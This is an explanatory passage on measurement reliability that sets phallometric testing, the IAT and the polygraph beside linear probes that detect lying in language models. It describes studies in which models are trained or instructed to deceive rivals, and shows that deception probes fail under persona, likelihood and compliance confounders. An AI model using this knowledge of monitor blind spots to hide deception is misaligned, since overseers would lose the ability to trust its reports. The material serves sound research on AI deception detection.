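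A high alpha may also reflect something other than preference. *An Evaluation of the Use of Phallometric Assessment* (Jones, 2014) analyzed the tests of 583 men in New Zealand prisons. Responses to nearly all the sexual categories correlated with each other, and a single common factor accounted for about 61% of the variation across 18 categories. Much of the test's consistency therefore reflects how strongly each man responds to sexual material in general.

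The usual remedy is to subtract one response from another, but this has a cost. Suppose that the responses to adult and child material each have a reliability of *r* and correlate with each other at *c*. If they also vary equally, then

*reliability of the difference = (r − c) ÷ (1 − c)*.

If two responses each have a reliability of *r* = 0.8 and their correlation is *c* = 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common and keeps the errors of both. A clinic can therefore get an unreliable preference score from two fairly reliable measurements.

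### Laboratories that measure differently

These figures come from particular laboratories, whose methods differ so much that Jones calls PPG a general approach rather than a single test. Marshall and Fernandez (2000) had already complained in *Phallometric testing with sexual offenders* that the studies have too many peculiarities to be compared.

The share of tests discarded as too weak depends heavily on the minimum response a laboratory requires. Jones applied three published minimums to the same 583 tests. A minimum of 2.5 mm would discard 9.4% of them, 6.75 mm would discard 41%, and 9.4 mm would discard 57%. With the same measurements, more than a third of the men would be non-responders in one laboratory and have a valid result in another.

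Some laboratories report responses as a percentage of full erection, but they don't agree on what a full erection is. Published estimates of the average increase in circumference include 25 mm and 47 mm, so a 5 mm response could be reported as 20% or about 11%. Responses can also vary with the technician. Adler tested 65 offenders with both a male and a female technician, and the heterosexual men generally responded more when the technician was a woman. A high retest correlation in one laboratory would therefore not show that another laboratory would reach the same conclusion about the same man.

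### The IAT on two occasions

The IAT has a more standard procedure and much more retest data. The average correlation between two sittings is 0.50. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2023) examined which parts of a person's performance last. It combined six datasets in which a total of 2,036 people took the race IAT twice, from a few minutes to two years apart.

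The team used two mathematical models that split performance into several processes. The simpler one assumes that a person either works out the correct key, with probability *C*, or fails to and follows an automatic association. Let *A* be the probability that the association leads to "good" when the person sees a White face. In a simplified version of the model, the chances of a correct answer are

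*C + (1 − C) × A* when White faces share a key with good words, and

*C + (1 − C) × (1 − A)* when they share a key with bad words.

Suppose someone sorts 60 items under each pairing and makes two mistakes with the first and four with the second. Solving the equations gives *C* = 0.90 and *A* = 0.67, a leaning towards White people. If the same person makes three mistakes with each pairing the next day, *C* is still 0.90, but *A* is 0.50, which means no leaning. *A* is much harder to measure than *C* because a change of one mistake in each pairing can shift it this much.

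The results fit this. Elder's team measured how well people kept their relative positions from one sitting to the next, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores were between 0.44 and 0.52 for measures of accuracy, such as *C*, and between 0.10 and 0.32 for measures of association. People's ability to do the task was therefore more stable than their associations, although the test isn't named after that ability.

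These low figures could mean that associations change from one occasion to the next, or that the test measures stable associations badly. To find out which, Elder and colleagues simulated new answers from each person's estimated values and checked whether the models could recover those values. In the largest dataset, the recovered values for the main association measures correlated with the originals at 0.78 to 0.83. Yet the measures' consistency between the two tests was only 0.10 to 0.14, although all 1,240 people took both in a single browser session. The researchers suggest that these associations depend on context. If so, the relevant context changed within that session, and a score that shifts so quickly can't describe a lasting tendency.

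Consistency also showed little sign of falling as the gap between tests grew, as it should if people's attitudes were slowly changing. However, the models use only right and wrong answers, while the ordinary IAT score depends mainly on reaction times, so the consistency figures for associations don't replace the 0.50 for the score as a whole.

### The error in one person's score

A retest correlation describes a group. To find out what it implies for one person, psychologists calculate the standard error of measurement, which estimates how far someone's scores would typically scatter around their true value:

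*SEm = SD × √(1 − r)*,

where *SD* is the standard deviation of scores in the group and *r* is the retest correlation. With an SD of 0.4 and a retest correlation of 0.5, the SEm is 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, which is 0.55. An observed D of 0.40, officially a "moderate" bias, is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.15 to 0.95. In the website's terms, that runs from no bias, or even a slight one in the opposite direction, to a strong one.

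The formula assumes that everyone's score is equally uncertain. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, avoided this assumption by bootstrapping. For each person, they drew 2,000 new samples from that person's responses, scored every sample and measured how much the scores varied. The table shows typical results for the race IAT at the website's cut-offs, next to the intervals from the formula.

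| Observed D | Label | Bootstrapped 95% interval | Interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.38 to 0.38 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 0.15 | weak | −0.21 to 0.51 | −0.40 to 0.70 |
| 0.35 | moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 | −0.20 to 0.90 |
| 0.65 | strong | 0.36 to 0.94 | 0.10 to 1.20 |

The bootstrapped intervals are narrower because they include only the noise within one sitting, while the formula also includes changes between sittings. Even by these narrower intervals, someone who scores exactly zero could have a moderate bias in either direction. The IAT was the most precise of the six reaction-time and similar tests that Cummins and Hussey compared. Project Implicit was still giving visitors a verdict on their bias in January 2023, but has since stopped.

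Repeated testing can reduce the error. If errors at different sittings are independent, averaging four sittings halves the SEm to 0.14. Reducing the margin to ±0.15, the width of the "weak" cut-off, would take 14 sittings.

### Why group averages can be stable

The same noisy test can estimate a group's average precisely, because some people score too high by chance and others too low, and these errors largely cancel out. If the scores of 1,000 people have an SD of 0.4, the standard error of their average is 0.4 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.013. If another 1,000 people from the same population took the test, their average would probably be within a few hundredths of the first.

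Pennington and colleagues describe a dispute over whether implicit bias is a personal trait. Average IAT scores for US states are more stable than the scores of individuals, and some psychologists conclude that implicit bias belongs more to places and situations than to people. Others reply that it is a personal trait that the test measures badly. Averages would be more stable in either case, so their stability doesn't show which side is right.

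Averaging doesn't remove an error that every measurement shares. If critics are right that the IAT's true neutral point lies above zero, the average for a million people will overstate their bias by the same amount as the average for a thousand. Similarly, if a probe reacts to any mention of fraud, its average score over a million answers will be very stable but will still partly reflect how often those answers mention fraud.

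### PPG, viewing time and self-report

Ward and colleagues published one of the most direct comparisons of PPG and viewing time in September 2026. They studied 146 committed men who had taken both tests within 30 days of each other, and checked whether the three PPG groups differed in viewing time.

They reported differences only for images of females. Men in the adult-arousal group took longer over images of women (*d* = 0.82), and men in the child-arousal group took longer over images of the youngest girls (*d* = 0.93) and of somewhat older girls (*d* = 0.55). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.93 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. Even with this largest difference, if we paired each man in one group with each man in the other, viewing time would rank about a quarter of the pairs the opposite way from PPG.

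The restriction to female images is less clear than it sounds. Ward and colleagues ran six comparisons, so they required a *p* value below 0.008. The comparison for the older girls missed this threshold, at 0.02, but they followed it up because the averages looked different. They didn't follow up two of the three comparisons for male images, which also came close, at 0.04. A real difference between male and female images is plausible, since 69% of the men called themselves heterosexual. The PPG score also pooled male and female material, which would obscure its relation to viewing time for either sex.

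The two tests disagree more when their averages are compared. With 80 ranked times per man, a category that held his attention no more than the others would average 40.5. The men whom PPG classified as more aroused by children averaged 53.2 for women and 40.4 for the youngest girls, so they still spent longer on women. Their gap was smaller than in the adult-arousal group, which averaged 61.2 and 31.2. The tests agree somewhat about how men compare with each other, but they can disagree about what a given man prefers, and an evaluator who has to write a report about one man needs them to agree on that.

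Earlier comparisons also gave mixed results. Studies of adolescents found weak positive correlations between raw PPG and viewing-time scores. When Babchishin and colleagues used difference scores, they found a negative correlation that was not statistically significant. Unreliable difference scores could explain the lack of a positive correlation even if both tests partly measure the same interest.

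When men have little reason to hide their arousal, their genital responses match what they report fairly well. *Agreement of self-reported and genital measures of sexual arousal* (Chivers, Seto and colleagues, 2010) combined 132 laboratory studies of 1,918 men and 2,505 women. The average correlation between genital response and reported arousal was 0.66 in men and 0.26 in women. The two measures share about 44% of their variation in men and 7% in women (the squares of the correlations). A genital response is therefore poor evidence of what a woman will say she feels. The correlation in men supports PPG as a measure of momentary arousal, but not necessarily of a lasting preference.

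Agreement was much worse in a 1995 study by Hunter and colleagues of 38 adolescents in a treatment programme. Clift and colleagues report that PPG and a questionnaire did not agree significantly in 10 of 14 categories. Hunter's team blamed the questionnaire, because the boys as a group admitted arousal to only one category of deviant material. That is reasonable, but the study used the same recordings as Becker's retest, in which some responses barely repeated from one day to the next. Concealment and noise could each explain some of the disagreement, and the correlations don't show how much.

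### Agreement between similar tests

Agreement between tests can mislead when they share a method, and this problem is central to the latest dispute over the IAT. In 2025, Axt and colleagues published an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposing views design together. They compared four indirect tests of racial attitudes with self-reports and with behavior in laboratory tasks. They modeled implicit and explicit attitudes as two hidden quantities and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between them. If that estimate is right, the indirect tests measure something largely distinct from what people report.

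Schimmack, the IAT critic, disputes this conclusion in Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, arguing that the four tests hardly agree with each other. Evaluative priming correlates at only about 0.08 with the supposed implicit attitude, so the attitude accounts for less than 1% of the variation in priming scores. For a test in which people judge unfamiliar symbols after seeing a face, the correlation is 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. The other two tests, the standard IAT and a version with one racial group instead of two, are nearly identical sorting tasks. The "implicit attitude" is therefore mostly whatever those two tasks have in common, which could include a general skill at such tasks.

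The published model assumes that the two IATs share nothing except the attitude. When Schimmack instead assumed that the standard IAT and the symbol test are equally valid, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rose to about 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.92. His criticism of the original assumption is convincing, but his estimate also depends on an assumption. The interval excludes 1, so even his model allows for a separate implicit attitude. Settling the dispute would require an indirect test that works differently from the IAT and is reliable enough to compare with it. The two candidates in this study were too weak.

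### Rebuilding a probe

Rerunning a finished probe hardly changes its score, so it is more informative to rebuild the probe and change an arbitrary choice to one another researcher might have made.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this 2,000 times in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe, which pairs true statements with honest or deceptive instructions, and varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in the probes' AUROCs came from each choice.

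| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on the options the team tried. They wrote dozens of pairs of instructions, some for quite different kinds of deception, but tried only three layers on Gemma. Testing a wider range of layers might have made the choice of layer look more important. AUROC also doesn't measure detection at a fixed threshold, which depended heavily on the layer in Goldowsky-Dill's experiment.

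The wording of the training instructions has a large effect. In one test, the model knew the answers to the questions but had a reason to lie. A probe trained with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, meaning it tended to score honest answers higher than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same test. The team chose this better probe after seeing the results, but the choice was fairly stable. When they picked the best probe using half of the data, they chose the same one in nine of ten random splits.

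Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception and that developers should choose a probe that matches the kind they are concerned about. This could be right, but as with the IAT, it is also convenient to explain disagreement between tests by saying that they measure different things. To check their conclusion, the team wrote new scenarios for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and ran all the probes on each kind. For eight of the 16 kinds, the probe built for that kind ranked in the top three, compared with about three expected by chance. The probes are therefore somewhat specialized, but half of them were not among the best at detecting the kind of deception they were built for.

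The probes also scored the same replies differently. Among six probes, including those for bluffing, concealment and overt lies, the average correlation was 0.53, about the same as between two sittings of the IAT. If the probes were interchangeable tests of one thing, the standard error of measurement would be √(1 − 0.53), or 0.69 standard deviations. A reply that scored one standard deviation above average could then have a true value from about 0.3 standard deviations below average to 2.3 above it. If the probes measure different things, that calculation doesn't apply, but then nobody should call any of them simply a deception probe.

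### Many directions for one label

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found another reason why two good probes may disagree. They had six small and medium-sized models argue for correct or incorrect answers to questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The best probes were more than 90% accurate. They then removed a probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance.

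Removing a direction *w* from an activation list *x* means calculating

*x′ = x − ((w·x) ÷ (w·w)) × w*.

In the two-activation example from the start, *w* was (3, 1). Removing that direction moves both the honest answer at (1, 1) and the lie at (4, 2) to (−0.2, 0.6). Every other lie also lands on the same point as an honest answer, so a second probe can't distinguish them. If a real model stored deception along a single line, one round of removal would also be enough. Boxo and colleagues needed about 20 rounds for one model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two larger ones.

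Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so two teams could build probes that do well on the same test and have almost nothing in common. On new material, one probe might flag text that the other doesn't, and their similar test results wouldn't have revealed this difference. The larger models don't necessarily have a hundred separate ideas of deception, however. Accuracy falls as the rounds go on, so the later directions carry less information. The models were also following instructions to argue for a wrong answer, so some directions may track wrongness, style or effort instead of deceit.

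### What a reliability report for a probe should contain

Rebuilding a simple probe can take minutes, whereas retesting hundreds of people takes years, so developers have little excuse for reporting a single probe's accuracy without showing how much it depends on how they built the probe. A useful report would cover at least these variations.

| What the developers change | What they report |
|---|---|
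| Random seed, which fixes chance choices such as the order and selection of training examples | The spread of scores for each reply, and the share of verdicts that flip |
| Layer | AUROC and detection rate at neighbouring layers, with the threshold reset each time |
| Paraphrases of the training instructions | Results for every wording, including the worst |
| Paraphrases of the test questions | How often a reworded question gets a different verdict |
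| Training set | Results for probes trained on other subjects and other kinds of lie |
| The whole design | Agreement with probes that other people built independently |

An average can hide the flipped verdicts. Ten rebuilt probes could all have an AUROC of 0.90 and still flag different replies. For an important finding, such as an apparent lie about a hidden goal, researchers should report how many of the rebuilt probes flagged that reply, because six out of ten would be much weaker evidence than ten out of ten.

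Raw agreement is also a poor measure when probes flag few replies. Two unrelated probes that each flag a random 1% of replies will give the same verdict about 98% of the time, because both clear nearly everything. The share of one probe's flagged replies that the other also flags is a more useful measure, and for these two probes it would be only 1%.

Using a new random seed or a second programmer is not enough to make two probes independent. Two probes trained on the same instructions to pretend may agree for the same reason that two versions of the IAT do. It would be better to compare such a probe with one trained on Hollinsworth and colleagues' yes-or-no answers, setting both to the same false-alarm rate and counting how many lies both catch.

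## Experiments that separate the target from its correlates

Tests that work in different ways can still agree because they respond to the same confounder. Researchers can check for this by varying the confounder while holding the target fixed, or by creating cases where a test of the target would give the opposite result from a test of the confounder.

Suppose lying adds *a* points to a score and fear adds *c*. If all the liars are afraid and none of the honest people are, the two groups differ by *a + c*. A gap of 10 points could mean that lying adds 10 and fear adds nothing, or that lying adds 2 and fear adds 8. Frightening some of the honest people and comparing them with the rest would measure *c*. The difference between calm liars and frightened honest people would be *a − c*, which is 10 in the first case and −6 in the second.

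Experimenters can't assign anyone a sexual preference, so PPG researchers test the same man more than once and change his physical state or the material between tests. AI researchers have more freedom because they can write examples that combine truth with almost any other property.

### Capacity for arousal and sexual preference

The simplest control in PPG is neutral material. *Double-blind, Placebo-controlled Trial of Sildenafil in Phallometric Testing* describes one Canadian laboratory's neutral trials, which combine landscapes with recordings about someone doing something non-sexual alone. The man wears the gauge, watches and listens for 54 seconds, as in every other trial, so his response shows how much the procedure and random changes in blood flow contribute to the measurements. But if he responds more to child material than to neutral material, he may be reacting to the sexual content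 rather than to the age of the person depicted. Comparing child material with adult material controls for this better, because both have sexual content.

Some men barely respond to anything. The laboratory averages each man's three largest responses to the sexual material and excludes him if the average is below one cubic centimetre, because changes that small also occur in men who aren't aroused. In the laboratory's data, classifications of men below this minimum were no better than chance.

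Excluding these men makes the remaining results more trustworthy but limits how many men the test can identify. In an earlier sample from the same laboratory, 16% of tests were uninterpretable because of weak responses and other problems. If 16 of 100 men with a preference for children give unusable results and the test flags 61% of the rest, it identifies 51 of the original 100.

A man's age, health and time since his last ejaculation all affect the size of his responses, so the minimum probably excludes older and unhealthy men more often.

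The trial examined whether a man's physical capacity for an erection changes how the test classifies his preference. Twenty-two men with an average age of 49 took the test twice, once after 100 mg of sildenafil (the drug sold as Viagra) and once after a placebo. Neither the men nor the investigators knew which session followed the drug. The drug increased responses by an average of 50%, but the pattern of responses stayed much the same. For each of the six categories of people shown, the men's z-scores in the two sessions correlated between 0.77 and 0.89, and 19 of the 22 men received the same classification both times.

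This is good evidence that the classification doesn't mainly reflect erectile capacity. It doesn't show that the classification is correct, since four men twice received a result that contradicted their stated preference for adults. The other three men's classifications changed between sessions. The drug may have caused this, or the test may be noisy. A group that took the placebo twice would have helped distinguish these explanations.

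Apart from any effect of the drug, responses in the trial were 53% larger in the first session than in the second, probably because the material was new. A clinic that compares raw responses before and after treatment could therefore see a large drop even if the treatment did nothing.

The choice of test material can also affect the result. Laboratories use videos, still pictures or sound, and the people shown may be clothed or unclothed. *Stimuli used in the measurement of problematic sexual interests* (2019), a review, concludes that this effect can be large and calls for a standard approach across laboratories. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to test the same men with several sets of material. If two laboratories test different men with different pictures, either difference could explain why their results disagree.

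### What else affects an IAT score

An attitude score shouldn't depend on someone's general speed at pressing keys. If the person in the earlier IAT example took twice as long over everything, the raw difference between the pairings would double from 150 to 300 milliseconds, but the standard deviation would also double, so D would still be 0.5. D therefore corrects for general slowness, but people also differ in how well they switch between sorting rules.

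Mierke and Klauer (2003), in *Method-Specific Variance in the Implicit Association Test*, used an IAT that had no attitude to measure. People sorted red and blue shapes by color, and shapes of other colors by size. All the red shapes were small and all the blue ones were large. When red and small shared a key, people could sort everything by size and ignore the color rule, but when red and large shared a key, they had to keep switching between the two rules.

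In the first experiment, 25 students were on average 374 milliseconds slower with the harder pairing. Their scores on two runs of the test correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.53 when another group took a flower-and-insect IAT twice. People presumably don't have different attitudes about whether red things are small, so the consistency probably reflects lasting differences in how well they switch rules. A high retest correlation on an ordinary IAT could partly reflect the same skill.

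The team then gave 67 people both tests. Those with larger effects on the shapes test tended to have larger effects on the flower-and-insect test, with a correlation of 0.39. An IAT for extraversion gave the same correlation when the researchers used only the size of its scores and not their direction. With direction included, its correlation with a standard extraversion questionnaire was just 0.24.

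These correlations come from raw time differences. The D score worked best of the remedies Mierke and Klauer tried. *Measuring Task-Switching Ability in the Implicit Association Test* also found that D reduced this kind of contamination in an IAT for anxiety. Researchers therefore have little reason to use the raw difference.

Rothermund and Wentura (2001), in *Figure-Ground Asymmetries in the Implicit Association Test (IAT)*, suggested that people may also simplify the task by looking for the more noticeable category in each pair. If the two noticeable categories share a key, people can press it for anything that stands out and the other key for everything else. Unpleasant and unfamiliar things both tend to attract attention, so this shortcut could look like a negative attitude towards whatever is unfamiliar.

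In the first experiment, 16 people sorted old and young people's names together with neutral words and meaningless strings of letters. They were still reliably faster with one pairing, although neither the words nor the strings were good or bad. In the second, eight people first searched for young names, a task meant to make those names stand out, and their IAT effect then reversed. These samples are tiny, but another team had found something similar after replacing the flowers in the flower-and-insect test with meaningless strings. On the usual interpretation, that team's results would mean that people dislike meaningless strings more than insects.

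*Underlying processes in the implicit association test* (2004) later separated the two explanations more carefully. One series of experiments changed which categories stood out while keeping their associations constant, and another did the reverse. Differences in how much the categories stood out affected the scores throughout.

However, differences in how much the categories stand out can't explain every IAT effect. Mierke and Klauer repeated their shapes test with 24 people, making the red shapes large and the blue ones small for half of them. The effect changed from 282 milliseconds in one direction to 336 in the other, although the categories should have stood out just as much as before. *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Interpretation of the Implicit Association Test*, which Klauer later wrote with three defenders of the IAT, including Greenwald and Nosek, disputes the claim that what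 stands out dominates people's performance. The experiments show that either mechanism can produce an IAT effect, so we can't tell from a single score how much each contributed.

Category labels can also affect the result. Rothermund and Wentura describe an experiment in which German participants sorted the same photographs of Black and white people under two pairs of labels. An IAT effect appeared with "German" and "foreign", but not with "white" and "black", so a researcher who used only the first pair might have reported a racial attitude. Röhner and Iliescu (2023), in *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, recommend mathematical models that separate the processes behind a score, like those Elder's team used, though these models still depend on assumptions about which processes are involved.

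### The innocent person's fear

The most important confounder for the polygraph is an innocent person's fear of being accused. Center for Inquiry (2005) points out that accusatory questions can alarm innocent people, who also know they could lose their job or freedom because of a bad result.

The comparison question test is supposed to control for general nervousness. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes the assumption behind it, that innocent people react more to the vague comparison questions than to the question about the crime. But the question about the crime has serious consequences, so if the polygraph mainly detects fear, innocent people will react more to that question and fail.

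Whether the polygraph detects lying or fear, guilty people should react strongly to the question about the crime, so catching them doesn't show which one it detects. To find out, researchers would need to test people who are known to be innocent but have a lot to lose, and neither mock crimes nor most field studies provide such people. The ideal experiment would make innocent people believe they might go to prison, which no ethics committee should allow.

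The concealed information test deals with fear better because, as *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* explains, it tests memory instead of trying to detect deception directly. An innocent person may be terrified, but doesn't know which of the possible weapons the culprit used, so fear shouldn't cause a stronger reaction to the right one. However, a witness or someone who has read about the crime may recognize the weapon too.

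### Models playing people with false beliefs

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for lying respond to truth or to things that usually accompany it. They asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs. Five were people who might exist today (such as a flat-earther), five came from fictional worlds, and five were historical figures (such as a medieval physician). The prompts described each character without saying how to answer.

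Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as an ordinary assistant and once as the character, for a total of 8,916 answers. For example, the assistant said the Moon landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed it in a studio. The team kept only questions that the ordinary assistant reliably answered correctly. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's usual view, even when the answer fitted the character's beliefs.

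The team tested eight earlier probes and a version of one adapted for conversations. At first, most did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and all the false ones followed a character's prompt, so a probe could have got a perfect score by recognizing the prompt and ignoring the answer.

To remove this clue, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. In one example, the prompt says the model is a conspiracy theorist, and the reply says either that the Moon landing was real or that it was faked. Both probes then scored worse than guessing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and Cooney and colleagues' probe, which relies on asking the model whether it lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

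The true answers were now text that the model probably wouldn't have written in that role, and probes might work badly on such text. To check this, the team placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt instead, which made the false answers the unnatural ones. Cooney and colleagues' probe then scored 0.991, so unnatural text can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the low scores may not be failures. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is flat isn't lying, and a probe for deceptive intent might be right not to flag a model playing that role. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that such answers aren't clear examples of deception, but argue that they can mislead users just as lies can. A low score on their test therefore counts more against a probe meant to detect falsehoods than against one meant to detect an intention to deceive.

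### Truth in conflict with other properties

The team then wrote three smaller sets of examples to find out what the probes were responding to. Each set put truth in conflict with a different property:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more likely than false ones. In this test, the model first sees a game in which wrong answers earn points, so that a wrong answer becomes the likelier continuation.
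- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with this belief.
- **Compliance.** The model has to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, and a wrong one appears in square brackets.

The table gives AUROCs for five of the earlier probes and the team's own on Llama 3.3 70B.

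| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Asking whether the last answer was a lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
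| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in conversations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus answers that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance results are the most worrying. Apart from the team's own, all but one of the probes scored below chance, most of them close to zero. They tended to rate a correct sum in the wrong brackets as more dishonest than a wrong sum in the right brackets. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance, but 0.196 on the first persona test and 0.000 on persona belief, so it often ranked answers backwards.

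The researchers suggest that this happens because developers train models to be honest. A dishonest answer then breaks a rule, and a probe trained on lies may partly learn to detect broken rules. Ordinary tests can easily miss this. For example, when Cooney and colleagues told 31 models either to lie or to be honest, a model that complied did so in both cases, so its lies and honest answers didn't differ in compliance. A probe with this flaw might wrongly flag a model that admits something it was instructed to hide.

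### A probe trained on conflicting examples

To build a probe that avoids these errors, von Klinski and colleagues added one kind of example to a training set of true and false statements. In these examples, the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, for instance by saying "always answer with No" and then asking whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction and the model assigns it a very low probability. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would misclassify these examples.

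The new probe's perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, since the team designed its training data with these confounders in mind. Its score of 0.976 on the persona answers is more impressive, because the training data contained no personas. When the team trained on statements about only cities and translations, adding the conflicting examples raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975, which is strong evidence that these examples caused most of the improvement.

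On two Gemma models, the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988 on persona answers when both followed the character's prompt. It did worst on fictional characters. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3, perhaps because the training text describes that world in such detail that its facts get mixed up with real ones.

The team warns that many other confounders probably remain, and its own results support this. On Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 on the persona answers, so something else must have misled it. The experiments also covered only short exchanges in which a prompt assigned the character, so they don't show what happens when a model gradually changes character during a long conversation.

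### A training set that can't separate two properties

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training examples can make a probe score below chance on a model's lies. Such a score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it.

In Jayabahu's experiments, a model learns a secret value, either 0 or 1. It should reveal the value to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the secret value and the required answer are the same in every example, so nobody can tell from those examples which of the two the probe has learned to read. Jayabahu calls this **perfect aliasing**.

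A model with two activations shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the first activation is 1 when the secret value is 1, and −1 when it is 0. The second is 3 when the required answer is 1, and −3 when it is 0. With allies, the model's activations are therefore (1, 3) for a secret value of 1 and (−1, −3) for a value of 0. A mass-mean probe takes the difference:

*w* = (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6).

The first probe relies mostly on the second activation because that activation varies more. The table shows the scores of this probe and of a second probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals.

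| Conversation | Secret value | Required answer | Activations | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

The first probe is always right with allies and always wrong with rivals, where its AUROC is 0. But the first activation contains the secret value in all four cases, and the second probe detects it. The average activation vector is (1, 0) when the secret value is 1 and (−1, 0) when it is 0. The difference between them, *w*, is (2, 0), so the required answer doesn't affect the probe's output.

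In conversations with rivals, whenever the first probe ranks a pair wrongly by the secret value, it ranks that pair correctly by the required answer, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer.

Jayabahu measured exactly that value, on average, in three copies of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the secret value, while probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. Reversing the first probe's scores would correct its answers for rivals but make them wrong for allies, so an auditor would need to know whether the model was lying before deciding whether to reverse them.

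Aliasing doesn't always lead to a low score. The ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on Llama and Mistral models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. The experiment shows only that a low score isn't enough to conclude that the model no longer encodes the truth. It doesn't show that aliasing caused other low scores, such as the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found.

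The successful probes had about twice as many training examples as the others, including labelled lies, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probes may just have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and then rose to 1.000. This suggests it wasn't just reading a copied word, but no model lied reliably in that version.

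The probes also did not show that the model used the value they found. When Jayabahu pushed the activations of one of the lying Gemma models along the successful probe's direction, at most two of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Retraining a probe for each comparison

Aliasing can also mislead researchers who compare a model under different conditions, such as before and after training. If they retrain the probe for each condition, they may attribute any change in its score to the model, even though the probe has also changed.

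Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, in 14 different wordings. Probes retrained for each wording, using only conversations with allies, had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single probe trained on a 15th wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986, although both were perfect with allies. Someone who saw only the retrained probe's result might have concluded that this wording made the model hide the truth.

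A fixed probe sometimes does worse than a retrained one. Fixed probes trained on stated secret values scored as low as 0.282 when a model had to work out the value, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before claiming that a model's representation of the truth has changed.

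## Faking, suppression and knowing one is tested

Even a test that separates a preference from everything that accompanies it can fail if people can change their scores on purpose. Psychologists measure how often people can do this by telling them to fake and counting how many succeed, but in a real assessment only the person being tested knows whether they are trying to fake.

### Men told to suppress their arousal

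The PPG study that found an AUROC of 0.65, *Inhibiting Sexual Arousal to Children* (Babchishin, Curry and colleagues, 2017), tested 1,136 men under normal instructions and again with instructions to inhibit their arousal. The average change was small to moderate. For most men, it was within measurement error, and 83% of the pedophilic men who had offended against children did not successfully suppress their arousal. *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?* notes that the AUROC didn't change significantly under suppression either. Very few of the men's characteristics were associated with the ability to suppress, so an evaluator would have trouble predicting who can do it.

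The 83% depends on the allowance for measurement error. If a man takes a test twice without trying to change anything, his second score will be lower about half the time. Counting every drop as suppression would therefore count half of the men who did nothing. A common rule accepts only changes larger than

*1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − r))*,

where *SD* is the standard deviation of scores and *r* is the test's reliability. The 2 is there because both scores contain error. Only 2.5% of men who did nothing would show a drop this large.

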